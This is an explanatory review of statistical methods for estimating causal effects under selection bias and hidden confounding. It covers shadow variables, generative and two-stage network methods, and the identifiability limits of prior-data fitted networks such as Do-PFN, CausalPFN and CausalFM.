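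To use the practice test as a shadow variable, let each released pass stand for $a$ trained candidates who passed, and each released fail for $b$ who failed. The practice test does not affect release, so $a$ and $b$ are the same in the first two rows:

$$300a + 25b = 500, \qquad 150a + 75b = 500.$$

The solution is $a = 4/3$ and $b = 4$, which means the officers released 75% of the passes and 25% of the fails. So $450 \times 4/3 = 600$ of the 1,000 trained candidates would pass. The same calculation for the untrained candidates gives $a=2$, $b=10$ and 400 passes. The effect is therefore 20 points, which is the correct value.

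Both parts of the definition are necessary. If the practice test did not predict the result, the two equations would be identical and would not determine $a$ and $b$. If the practice test influenced release directly, $a$ and $b$ would differ between the rows.

A two-valued shadow variable is enough for a two-valued outcome, but three grades would give three unknowns and still only two equations. For a continuous outcome, *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) requires at least one continuous shadow variable and further conditions. The officers must also release some results at every level. If they never released a fail, no multiplier could represent the candidates who failed, so the method would not work with a strict cutoff like the one in the original pilot story.

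For continuous scores, the same reasoning gives a formula for the unselected. Among candidates with the same covariates and training,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid V, S=0] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\omega(Y)\,Y \mid V, S=1]}{\mathbb{E}[\omega(Y) \mid V, S=1]}, \qquad \omega(y) = \frac{P(S=0 \mid y)}{P(S=1 \mid y)}.$$

For the trained candidates in the table, $\omega$ is 1/3 for a pass and 3 for a fail. A network can learn $\omega$ by comparing $V$ between selected and unselected people.

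### Training a network to find one

Finding a shadow variable normally takes expert knowledge of how selection worked. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to learn one instead in *Learning Shadow Variable Representation for Treatment Effect Estimation under Collider Bias*. A network computes a representation from the recorded data, and a second component tests whether it meets the conditions for a shadow variable. The network keeps producing new representations until one passes. An effect estimator then uses that representation as its shadow variable. In their experiments, this method outperformed existing estimators under collider bias.

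A network can create a shadow variable only if some part of the covariates predicts the outcome and played no separate role in selection. Repeated testing is also risky. If 20 invalid candidates each had a 5% chance of passing and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

### Generating the people who are missing

A companion paper, *A Generative Approach for Treatment Effect Estimation under Collider Bias* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), requires a small random sample of the whole population instead of a shadow variable. This sample might come from paying people to respond or contacting them repeatedly. The method is for datasets that have no record of the unselected people, not even their covariates or treatment, such as a study of vaccination based on people who chose to get tested for COVID-19. It assumes there are no hidden confounders.

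Their method, C2GAM, trains two generating networks against two discriminators:

1. One network labels each person in the small sample as someone the large dataset would or would not have selected.
2. The other turns random numbers into artificial unselected people, each with covariates, a treatment and an outcome.
3. One discriminator compares the real selected people with those labelled as selected, and the other compares the artificial people with those labelled as unselected. The generating networks adjust until the discriminators can't tell the groups apart.
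4. The labels determine how many artificial people to add. If they mark 60% of the small sample as unselected, 10,000 real people need 15,000 artificial ones.

The method also pulls the combined data towards the distribution of the small sample. The two datasets don't determine what share of the population is unselected, because different shares can produce the same mixture. This doesn't matter if the mixture is right, since the estimator uses only the mixture.

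In the main simulation, each person had 20 covariates, and the large dataset had 10,000 people. The estimator was counterfactual regression, a network that makes the representations of treated and untreated people similar. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated effect for an individual, first for selected people and then for unselected people. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 4.5.

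| Training data | 500 people in the small sample | 100 people in the small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample only | 1.55 / 1.58 | 4.02 / 3.62 |
| Large dataset only | 2.02 / 2.83 | 1.81 / 2.58 |
| Both, pooled | 2.11 / 2.96 | 2.17 / 3.05 |
| Large dataset plus generated people | 0.98 / 1.08 | 1.44 / 1.79 |

Pooling did not help because 500 representative people hardly change a dataset of 10,000. Weighting the large dataset with the labels, without generating synthetic people, gave errors of about 1.65 in the first setting.

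Li and colleagues also used real covariates from a study of premature infants, with simulated outcomes. They imitated selection by removing untreated infants whose mothers drank and whose scores were below average. Reweighting could not restore this group because none of its members remained in the data. C2GAM could learn about the group only from a representative sample of 60 infants. Its best version had errors of 1.06 and 0.98, compared with 1.31 and 1.49 for the best method without that sample. The gain was small on records of twins, where one twin's actual outcome stood in for what would have happened to the other. The error for unselected twins was 0.30, compared with 0.33 from the small sample alone.

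### Using the instrument for both biases

C2GAM would not correct for the pilots' passion. Li and colleagues designed two-stage shadow inclusion (2SSI) for that problem. It needs an instrument but no separate shadow variable, and it also needs the covariates and treatment of the unselected candidates, though not their scores.

In the first stage, a network predicts training from the covariates and the instrument. It uses data on all the candidates, so selection doesn't bias it. The residual $R$ is actual minus predicted training. In the earlier example with letters, a candidate who trains for 15 hours has a residual of 5 without a letter and 0 with one, so the candidate without a letter is probably keener.

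The second stage uses the residual in two ways:

- **As a stand-in for passion.** Someone with 15 hours and no letter has the same residual as someone with 20 hours and a letter. If passion and the letter have additive effects on training, the two are equally keen, and comparing their scores shows the effect of the extra hours.
- **As a shadow variable.** Among candidates with 15 hours of training, a higher residual means more passion and therefore a higher expected score. Officers who know neither passion nor letters can't act on it, except through the score.

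One network then predicts scores for selected candidates from the covariates, training and $R$. Other networks estimate how selection depends on the score and predict scores for unselected candidates. The final estimate averages the two predictions, weighted by the probability of selection.

An instrument may also influence selection directly. 2SSI therefore learns a representation $\Phi$ of the instrument that predicts selection but carries as little information as possible about the treatment, and holds $\Phi$ fixed too. This step looks doubtful when the instrument is a single number. Once covariates and training are fixed, the residual can vary only because the instrument varies. If $\Phi$ captures all the instrument's influence on selection, the residual may have no variation left. If $\Phi$ captures less, the residual is still related to selection and isn't a valid shadow variable.

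### Ticket prices and schooling

Li and colleagues did not have data on pilots. They tested 2SSI on a standard simulation of how ticket prices affect sales, in which a hidden variable influences both and the cost of fuel is the instrument. They added a rule that made selection depend on price and sales, and drew 10,000 units in each of 20 runs. The table shows the mean squared error, on the paper's scale, at medium strength of both biases:

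| Method | Bias it addresses | Selected units | Unselected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection weights | Selection on recorded variables | 1.06 | 12.39 |
| Kernel instrumental variables | Hidden confounding | 0.40 | 7.00 |
| Residual without the shadow step | Hidden confounding | 1.05 | 6.67 |
| Shadow variable without the residual | Selection on the outcome | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| 2SSI | Both | 0.15 | 1.28 |

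Weaker hidden confounding raised 2SSI's error on the unselected units to 2.00, because the residual then carried less information about the outcome. Its lead also shrank when a picture of a handwritten digit replaced the customer type, with an error on unselected units of 5.68 against 6.64 for the next best method.

The simulation hardly tests the doubtful step, because fuel cost had only a small direct influence on selection. Removing that influence left the error almost unchanged, at 1.25. Dropping the requirement that $\Phi$ be uninformative about the treatment raised the error to 1.91.

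The other test used real survey data on women's schooling and number of children, with birth in the first half of the year as the instrument. The researchers created the selection by hiding some outcomes. 2SSI came closest overall to a textbook's estimate from the complete data, while most other methods gave effects near zero. But the textbook's figure is also an estimate, so the true effect is unknown. Li and colleagues describe the textbook's estimate as positive, which is surprising because women with more schooling usually have fewer children.

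They also describe 2SSI as the first approach to address hidden confounding and selection together. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* (2022) had already done so, though only for one type of vaccine study. Its method detects the confounding with negative controls, such as an outcome that the vaccine can't affect.

### What the data can check

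An analyst can check whether a shadow variable predicts the outcome among selected people. It is harder to check whether the variable is independent of selection given the outcome, because the outcome is missing for people who were not selected.

Suppose the officers did see the practice test, and released 40% instead of 25% of the fails among trained candidates who did well on it. The first equation becomes $300a + 40b = 500$, and the solution implies that they released 94% of passes and 22% of fails. Those figures look plausible, but the estimated effect of training drops from 20 points to 8. If they had released 50% of those fails, the solution would imply that they released 120% of the passes, which is impossible and would expose the mistake. The data can therefore rule out some invalid shadow variables but not all.

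A valid shadow variable can also be too weak. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) simulated samples of 500 with a shadow variable that had a correlation of 0.05 with the unexplained part of the outcome. Using this variable gave a typical error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 from ignoring the missing outcomes. Adding a penalty to stabilise the shadow-variable estimate reduced its error to 0.46.

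Bücker also re-examined records from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications and had repayment data only for those. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, had in effect used the applicant's months at the current address as a shadow variable. That variable barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. Of 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed the minimum, but it was unsuitable because the bank had relied on it heavily when choosing whom to accept. None of six characteristics in 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club was usable either.

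Bücker argues that this happens because a lender trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it. Officers trying to find good pilots have the same incentive, so a shadow variable would have to be something they could not see. The residual might qualify, but if the officers knew who had received letters, they could infer passion the way the network does. An interview that revealed enthusiasm would break the assumption that passion doesn't affect selection directly. We also can't confirm from the released data that the letters affected scores only through training.

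### Newer approaches

Some recent methods report a range instead of a single number. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) does this by using a language model's output as a weak shadow variable, one that may not contain enough information to determine the answer. The ranges for an average outcome had a mean width of 0.23, compared with 2.05 for a benchmark method, and their midpoints were off by 0.06 on average. The method still requires the output to be unrelated to selection once the outcome is known.

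*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) handles selection and confounding using two regressions and a second data source. The method requires recorded proxies that make selection independent of the outcome. The pilots' paperwork would not provide them if release depended on the score itself.

Other work extends shadow variables to data collected over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) studies sequences of decisions with some rewards missing, and uses the state after each decision as the shadow variable. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) uses a shadow variable when comparing changes in treated and untreated groups. It cautions that even a valid shadow variable does not guarantee identification, which analysts have to check for each model. *Off-Policy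 Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) suggests pre-treatment measurements as candidate shadow variables, and advises testing how much the result changes with the choice.

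## Networks pretrained on simulated causal models

Every correction described so far requires an assumption about the causal graph behind the data, for example that tumour size is a collider or that reminder letters affect scores only through training. In 2025 several groups proposed moving this work into a network's training. They simulate a very large number of datasets from known causal models, along with the results of interventions, and train one network to predict those results from the observational data. The network can then estimate effects from a new table without the user supplying a graph.

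A network pretrained on simulated causal models is called a prior-data fitted network (PFN). The prior is the distribution from which the simulator draws its causal models. The best-known example, TabPFN, makes ordinary predictions from tables and is not trained to estimate causal effects.

### How Do-PFN works

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a transformer by repeating these steps:

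1. The simulator draws a random causal graph with up to ten variables. Each variable is a simple non-linear function of a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus noise. One variable is a yes-or-no treatment and another is the outcome.
2. It generates an observational table of 10 to 2,200 rows, in which the treatment depends on its causes.
3. It generates further units and records their covariates. It then sets each unit's treatment to 0 or 1, regardless of the treatment's causes, and computes the outcome.
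4. The transformer receives the whole observational table, plus the covariates and the imposed treatment of one of the new units. It outputs a probability distribution for that unit's outcome.
5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the actual outcome. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The network trained on millions of causal models, but it is small, and training took two days on one graphics card. Its weights stay fixed after training. The user supplies a table and marks the treatment and the outcome, and the network predicts the outcome under each treatment. The estimated effect for a unit with the given covariates is the difference between the two mean predictions.

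The network's input includes an entire table $D$, and the outcomes it learns from come from interventions. Its mean prediction therefore converges to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(t), x, D] = \sum_\psi P(\psi \mid x, D)\; \mathbb{E}_\psi[Y \mid do(t), x],$$

where $\psi$ runs over the simulator's causal models. Each model contributes its own answer, weighted by how often the simulator draws it and how well it explains the data.

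Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Do-PFN estimated effects about as well as a method given the true graph. They also trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same causal models to predict observational outcomes. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions much better than Dont-PFN, and this improvement came from its interventional training data.

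One of the six graphs has a confounder that no method could observe. Every method did worse when confounders were hidden, but Do-PFN still had the lowest error. This is surprising, because in that graph the data don't determine the effect.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a table has only two columns, $T$ and $Y$, and the simulator draws one of two worlds with equal probability. In the direct world, $T$ is standard normal and

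$$Y = T + \text{standard normal noise}.$$

In the confounded world, $U$ and $e$ are independent standard normal variables, nobody records them, and

$$T = \frac{U+e}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Y = \sqrt2\,U.$$

In both worlds, $T$ has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Because the variables are jointly normal with mean zero, these three numbers determine their joint distribution, so tables from the two worlds follow the same distribution. But raising $T$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 1 in the direct world and has no effect on $Y$ in the confounded one.

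Any table is equally probable in both worlds, so each world's probability stays at one half no matter how many rows are observed. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, which is wrong in both worlds. If the simulator drew the direct world nine times out of ten, the best answer would be 0.9. The total association in the data is 1, but only the simulator's settings determine how much of it counts as an effect. Do-PFN accepts only yes-or-no treatments, but the hidden coin that sets both $T$ and $Y$ creates the same problem for those.

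Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't determine every effect. They think it did well with the hidden confounder because a causal model can leave traces in the data that narrow down the possibilities. For example, suppose $U$ and $e$ in the confounded world were coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then $T$ would be $-\sqrt2$, $0$ or $\sqrt2$. $Y$ would equal $T$ at the two extremes and be random only when $T=0$. An unconfounded world could produce the same data only if its noise vanished at the extremes. Do-PFN's simulator would never generate such a world, because it adds noise that doesn't depend on a variable's causes, so the network could infer that there was a hidden confounder.

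This inference is sound if real mechanisms resemble the simulator's. If they don't, the network could draw the wrong conclusion from the same trace. Robertson and colleagues tested the network mostly on simulated data with the same kinds of mechanism as in training. They also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law students, but the "true" effects there came from models fitted to widely accepted causal graphs. Those tests show agreement with a graph-based analysis, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an experiment.

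### CausalPFN assumes that nothing is hidden

A simulator can avoid the ambiguity by generating only data without hidden confounding. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) start from a real or synthetic table and choose some columns as covariates and two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the covariates then sets each row's probability of treatment strictly between 0 and 1, so there is no hidden confounding and overlap holds.

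They proved that, under mild conditions, the mean of the exact posterior converges to the truth for almost every causal model in the prior if and only if the prior is identifiable, meaning that the observational distribution determines the expected outcomes under each treatment. Their prior meets this condition, but a prior that includes both of the worlds above does not.

CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating individual effects across 310 benchmark datasets, at 2.3 versus 3.6 for the next method. For average effects, it was about level with the best conventional methods. These benchmarks also assume that the recorded covariates include every confounder, so they don't test cases where some are missing. In the two-column example, a network with this kind of prior would settle on an effect of 1 in both worlds, and the uncertainty in its estimate would shrink as the table grew.

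Colliders can also bias these networks' estimates. CausalPFN's prior contains only models in which adjusting for all the covariates is right, so on the simulated lung cancer patients it would probably adjust for tumour size, a collider, and underestimate the benefit of treatment by about half.

Balazadeh and colleagues found that the network's intervals were reliable on the kind of data it had trained on but much too narrow on other kinds. They corrected this by rescaling the output distributions until the intervals covered the observed outcomes often enough. Rescaling can't reveal a hidden confounder, because a model with a direct effect and no confounder fits the confounded observations perfectly.

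### CausalFM and the front door

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) allows hidden confounding only where something else in the data compensates for it. Its framework, CausalFM, uses a separate prior for each causal setting, and the user has to specify which setting applies. One setting has no hidden confounders, and another has an instrumental variable, such as the letters sent to random pilots.

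The third setting is front-door adjustment. It requires a recorded mediator that carries the treatment's entire effect and that the hidden confounder doesn't influence directly. Take the sleeping pills at hospital A, where pill takers' lung disease was 2.2 points worse, mostly because more of them smoked. Suppose nobody had recorded smoking, but the pills damage the lungs only by slowing breathing at night, and smoking doesn't affect the breathing rate. The analyst can then work in two steps:

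1. Pill takers breathe 2 breaths a minute more slowly than other patients. Smoking doesn't distort this comparison, because the only path through it, pills ← smoking → lung disease ← breathing, is closed at lung disease.
2. Among patients who take the same pills, each breath a minute slower goes with 0.5 points more lung disease. Holding pill use fixed closes the path breathing ← pills ← smoking → lung disease.

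The effect of the pills is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ point, which is correct. For a mediator $M$ with separate values, the general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(t)] = \sum_m P(m \mid t) \sum_{t'} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m, t']\,P(t').$$

CausalFM doesn't apply this formula explicitly. It learns to estimate the effect from simulated datasets in which the front-door conditions hold. The table shows its typical error (root mean squared error) in effects for units with given covariates, on simulated data:

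| Method | No hidden confounder | Yes-or-no instrument | Continuous instrument | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFM | 0.515 | 0.422 | 0.579 | 0.847 |
| Do-PFN | 0.586 | 0.523 | 0.675 | 1.274 |
| CausalPFN | 0.557 | – | – | – |
| Best conventional method | 0.563 | 0.427 | 0.516 | 0.889 |

CausalFM beat Do-PFN in every setting, most clearly in the front-door setting. Its lead over the best conventional methods was small compared with the variation between datasets, and it did worse than those methods when the instrument was continuous. CausalFM had the advantage of being given information about which setting applied.

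Ma and colleagues also proved a general version of the problem with the two worlds. If a prior gives positive probability to models that match the observational data but have the wrong effect, the estimate can't converge to the true effect for every possible true model, unless the errors happen to cancel. They direct this criticism at Do-PFN.

### The reply: a distribution and an open prior

Defenders of broad priors can answer that 0.5 only summarizes the posterior distribution, which in the example gives probability one half to an effect of 0 and one half to an effect of 1. More data should not change those probabilities. Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN's output was more spread out when there was a hidden confounder, and that its intervals in those cases contained the outcome about as often as they should.

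That result depends on where the test data came from. A probability of one half is well calibrated if half of all such tables come from the confounded world. But if nine out of ten do in some field of medicine, the network will be miscalibrated there, and nobody could tell from the tables.

*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) defines identifiability relative to a prior. An effect is identifiable if, for a stated prior and a finite sample, some estimator in a stated class comes within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. This definition can help answer practical questions that the classical theory leaves open, such as whether 50 rows are enough. In the two-world example with equal weights, no estimator comes within 0.1 of the truth more than half the time, so the effect isn't identifiable at that tolerance for any $\delta$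 below one half. But if the prior gives the direct world 95%, always answering 1 succeeds 95% of the time. The effect then counts as identifiable with $\delta = 0.05$, even though the estimator ignores the data. The definition makes the prior explicit, but a user still needs a reason to believe that prior.

Do-PFN predicts a distribution of outcomes rather than effects, so its spread combines uncertainty about the effect with variation between people. With $T$ set to 1, outcomes have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the direct world, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41 in the confounded one. Mixing the two gives a distribution with a single peak and a standard deviation of 1.32, from which a user could not tell that the effect is either 0 or 1.

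Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, point out that Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from one outcome per unit. Anyone who derives a distribution of individual effects from their output therefore has to treat the outcomes with and without treatment as independent. In the example, this would spread the estimated effect around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Danisman and colleagues instead simulate both outcomes for each unit, with the same noise, and train the network to predict the pair. In the example, a perfectly trained network would produce two spikes, at 0 and 1. In their experiments, joint training improved both estimates and uncertainty in most settings. It makes what the prior implies easier to see, but the heights of the spikes still come from the prior.

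Another approach is to have the network output a warning. In *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, Talupula and Sharma (2026) trained a network for industrial time series that also outputs scores for how strong the hidden confounding is and whether the data can identify the effect. They describe these scores as learned heuristics without formal guarantees. In the two-world example, such a network could correctly learn that the effect is not identifiable, but it would have to give the same confounding score in both worlds.

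### What 2026 studies found

Even when the data include every confounder, such a network can converge poorly. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM can favour datasets with almost no confounding. The network then adjusts too little for confounding, and more data may not correct this.

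This is compatible with the convergence proof for CausalPFN, which covers the exact posterior for almost every model drawn from the prior and doesn't establish how fast the estimate converges. Melnychuk and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which the posterior for the average effect should match the normal distribution of the best conventional estimator as the sample grows. That estimator's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and a bias that shrinks more slowly makes the network's intervals miss the truth too often.

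Their remedy corrects the network's posterior using the weighted prediction errors from the doubly robust estimator. This needs a propensity score, which none of the three causal networks provides, so they worked mainly with TabPFN. They left out Do-PFN because it doesn't require effects to be identifiable and so overestimates uncertainty. The corrected intervals agreed with the conventional ones in large samples, and in small samples were often better calibrated than those of other Bayesian methods. The correction assumes that there are no hidden confounders, so it would not help with the two worlds.

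Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison of the networks so far in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They simulated 40 worlds and kept the data and true effects fixed while changing which variables the estimators were given. One version included the confounder, while others left it out but included a mediator, an instrument or two noisy measurements of the confounder.

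CausalFM had the lowest error in the version with the instrument. In the other three versions, the best method was TabPFN combined with an explicit formula for that setting, such as the front-door formula. The errors of most methods rose sharply when the researchers hid the confounder and supplied nothing in its place. CausalPFN and Do-PFN received the instrument and the noisy measurements as ordinary covariates, with no indication of what they were, so their weaker results partly reflect missing information.

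Jung and colleagues also changed the worlds to test whether the estimates changed correctly. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome leaves the treatment effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates shifted considerably. Doubling the mediator's influence on the outcome doubles the treatment effect, but Do-PFN's estimates tracked this change poorly. TabPFN with explicit formulas generally did better on both tests.

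Results on more realistic data were mixed. On a standard benchmark with real covariates, the best TabPFN combination had a mean squared error of 1.1, compared with 3.2 for CausalPFN, 23.6 for CausalFM and 31.5 for Do-PFN. But CausalPFN did best on one job-training dataset. The researchers also used data from three randomised trials and had each method estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before treatment began, such as earlier earnings, where the true effect is zero. TabPFN combinations had the lowest error in two trials and CausalFM in the third.

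These results weaken the case for relying on a causal network to select the method. TabPFN with a formula was usually at least as accurate, and it requires the analyst to state the causal assumption.

### Sensitivity analysis

Ma and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis to anyone who doubts the assumptions behind an estimate. The analyst states how strong hidden confounding might be, and the method computes the range of effects compatible with both the data and that strength, without averaging over possible causal models.

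The two-column table shows how this works. The direct and confounded worlds belong to a larger family, in which $Y = \beta T + \gamma U + \text{noise}$, all variables are normal, and $T$ and the hidden $U$ have correlation $r$. If these models must reproduce the observed variances and covariance, the effect $\beta$ has to satisfy

$$|\beta - 1| \le \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

| Largest correlation between hidden confounder and treatment | Possible effects of $T$ |
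|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 to 1.58 |
| 0.71 | 0 to 2 |

The data support a positive effect unless a hidden variable has a correlation of at least 0.71 with the treatment, as it does in the confounded world. Researchers can debate how likely such a variable is. For example, if the strongest recorded confounder has a correlation of 0.3 with the treatment, the hidden variable's correlation would have to be more than twice as large.

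Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network to compute such ranges without assuming linear models. For people with covariates $x$, they limit how much the distribution of the hidden confounder $U$ can differ between everyone and those who received treatment $a$:

$$\Delta\big(P(U \mid x),\, P(U \mid x, a)\big) \le \Gamma.$$

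$\Delta$ is a measure of difference that the analyst chooses, and $\Gamma$ is the stated strength. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest average outcomes under treatment $a$ among all models that satisfy this limit and match the observed data.

Existing methods usually have to solve a new optimisation problem for each dataset, treatment and value of $\Gamma$. Javurek and colleagues do the optimisation during training instead. A simulated causal model has one true effect, so they have to compute the bounds that serve as training labels. For each simulated dataset, they maximise and minimise the average outcome, with a penalty for large values of $\Delta$. Varying the penalty gives bounds for a series of strengths. The network learns to predict these bounds from the dataset, and on new data it is orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately. Researchers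 can therefore plot how the range widens with $\Gamma$, whereas many would otherwise check only one or two values.

Javurek and colleagues considered training the network to output a posterior for the effect and taking an interval from it. They rejected this because data can determine the bounds on the effect but not which values within them are more probable, so the prior alone would determine the posterior's shape between the bounds. This is a strong objection to relying on Do-PFN's posterior when there may be a hidden confounder. A posterior is still useful to someone with real evidence about how common confounding is, but a simulator's default settings don't provide that evidence.

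$\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the data either, so the analyst has to justify its value. The bounds also assume overlap and data from the whole population of interest. They account for a hidden cause of treatment and outcome, but not for how people entered the dataset, so they would not have corrected the bias in the COVID-19 recordings.
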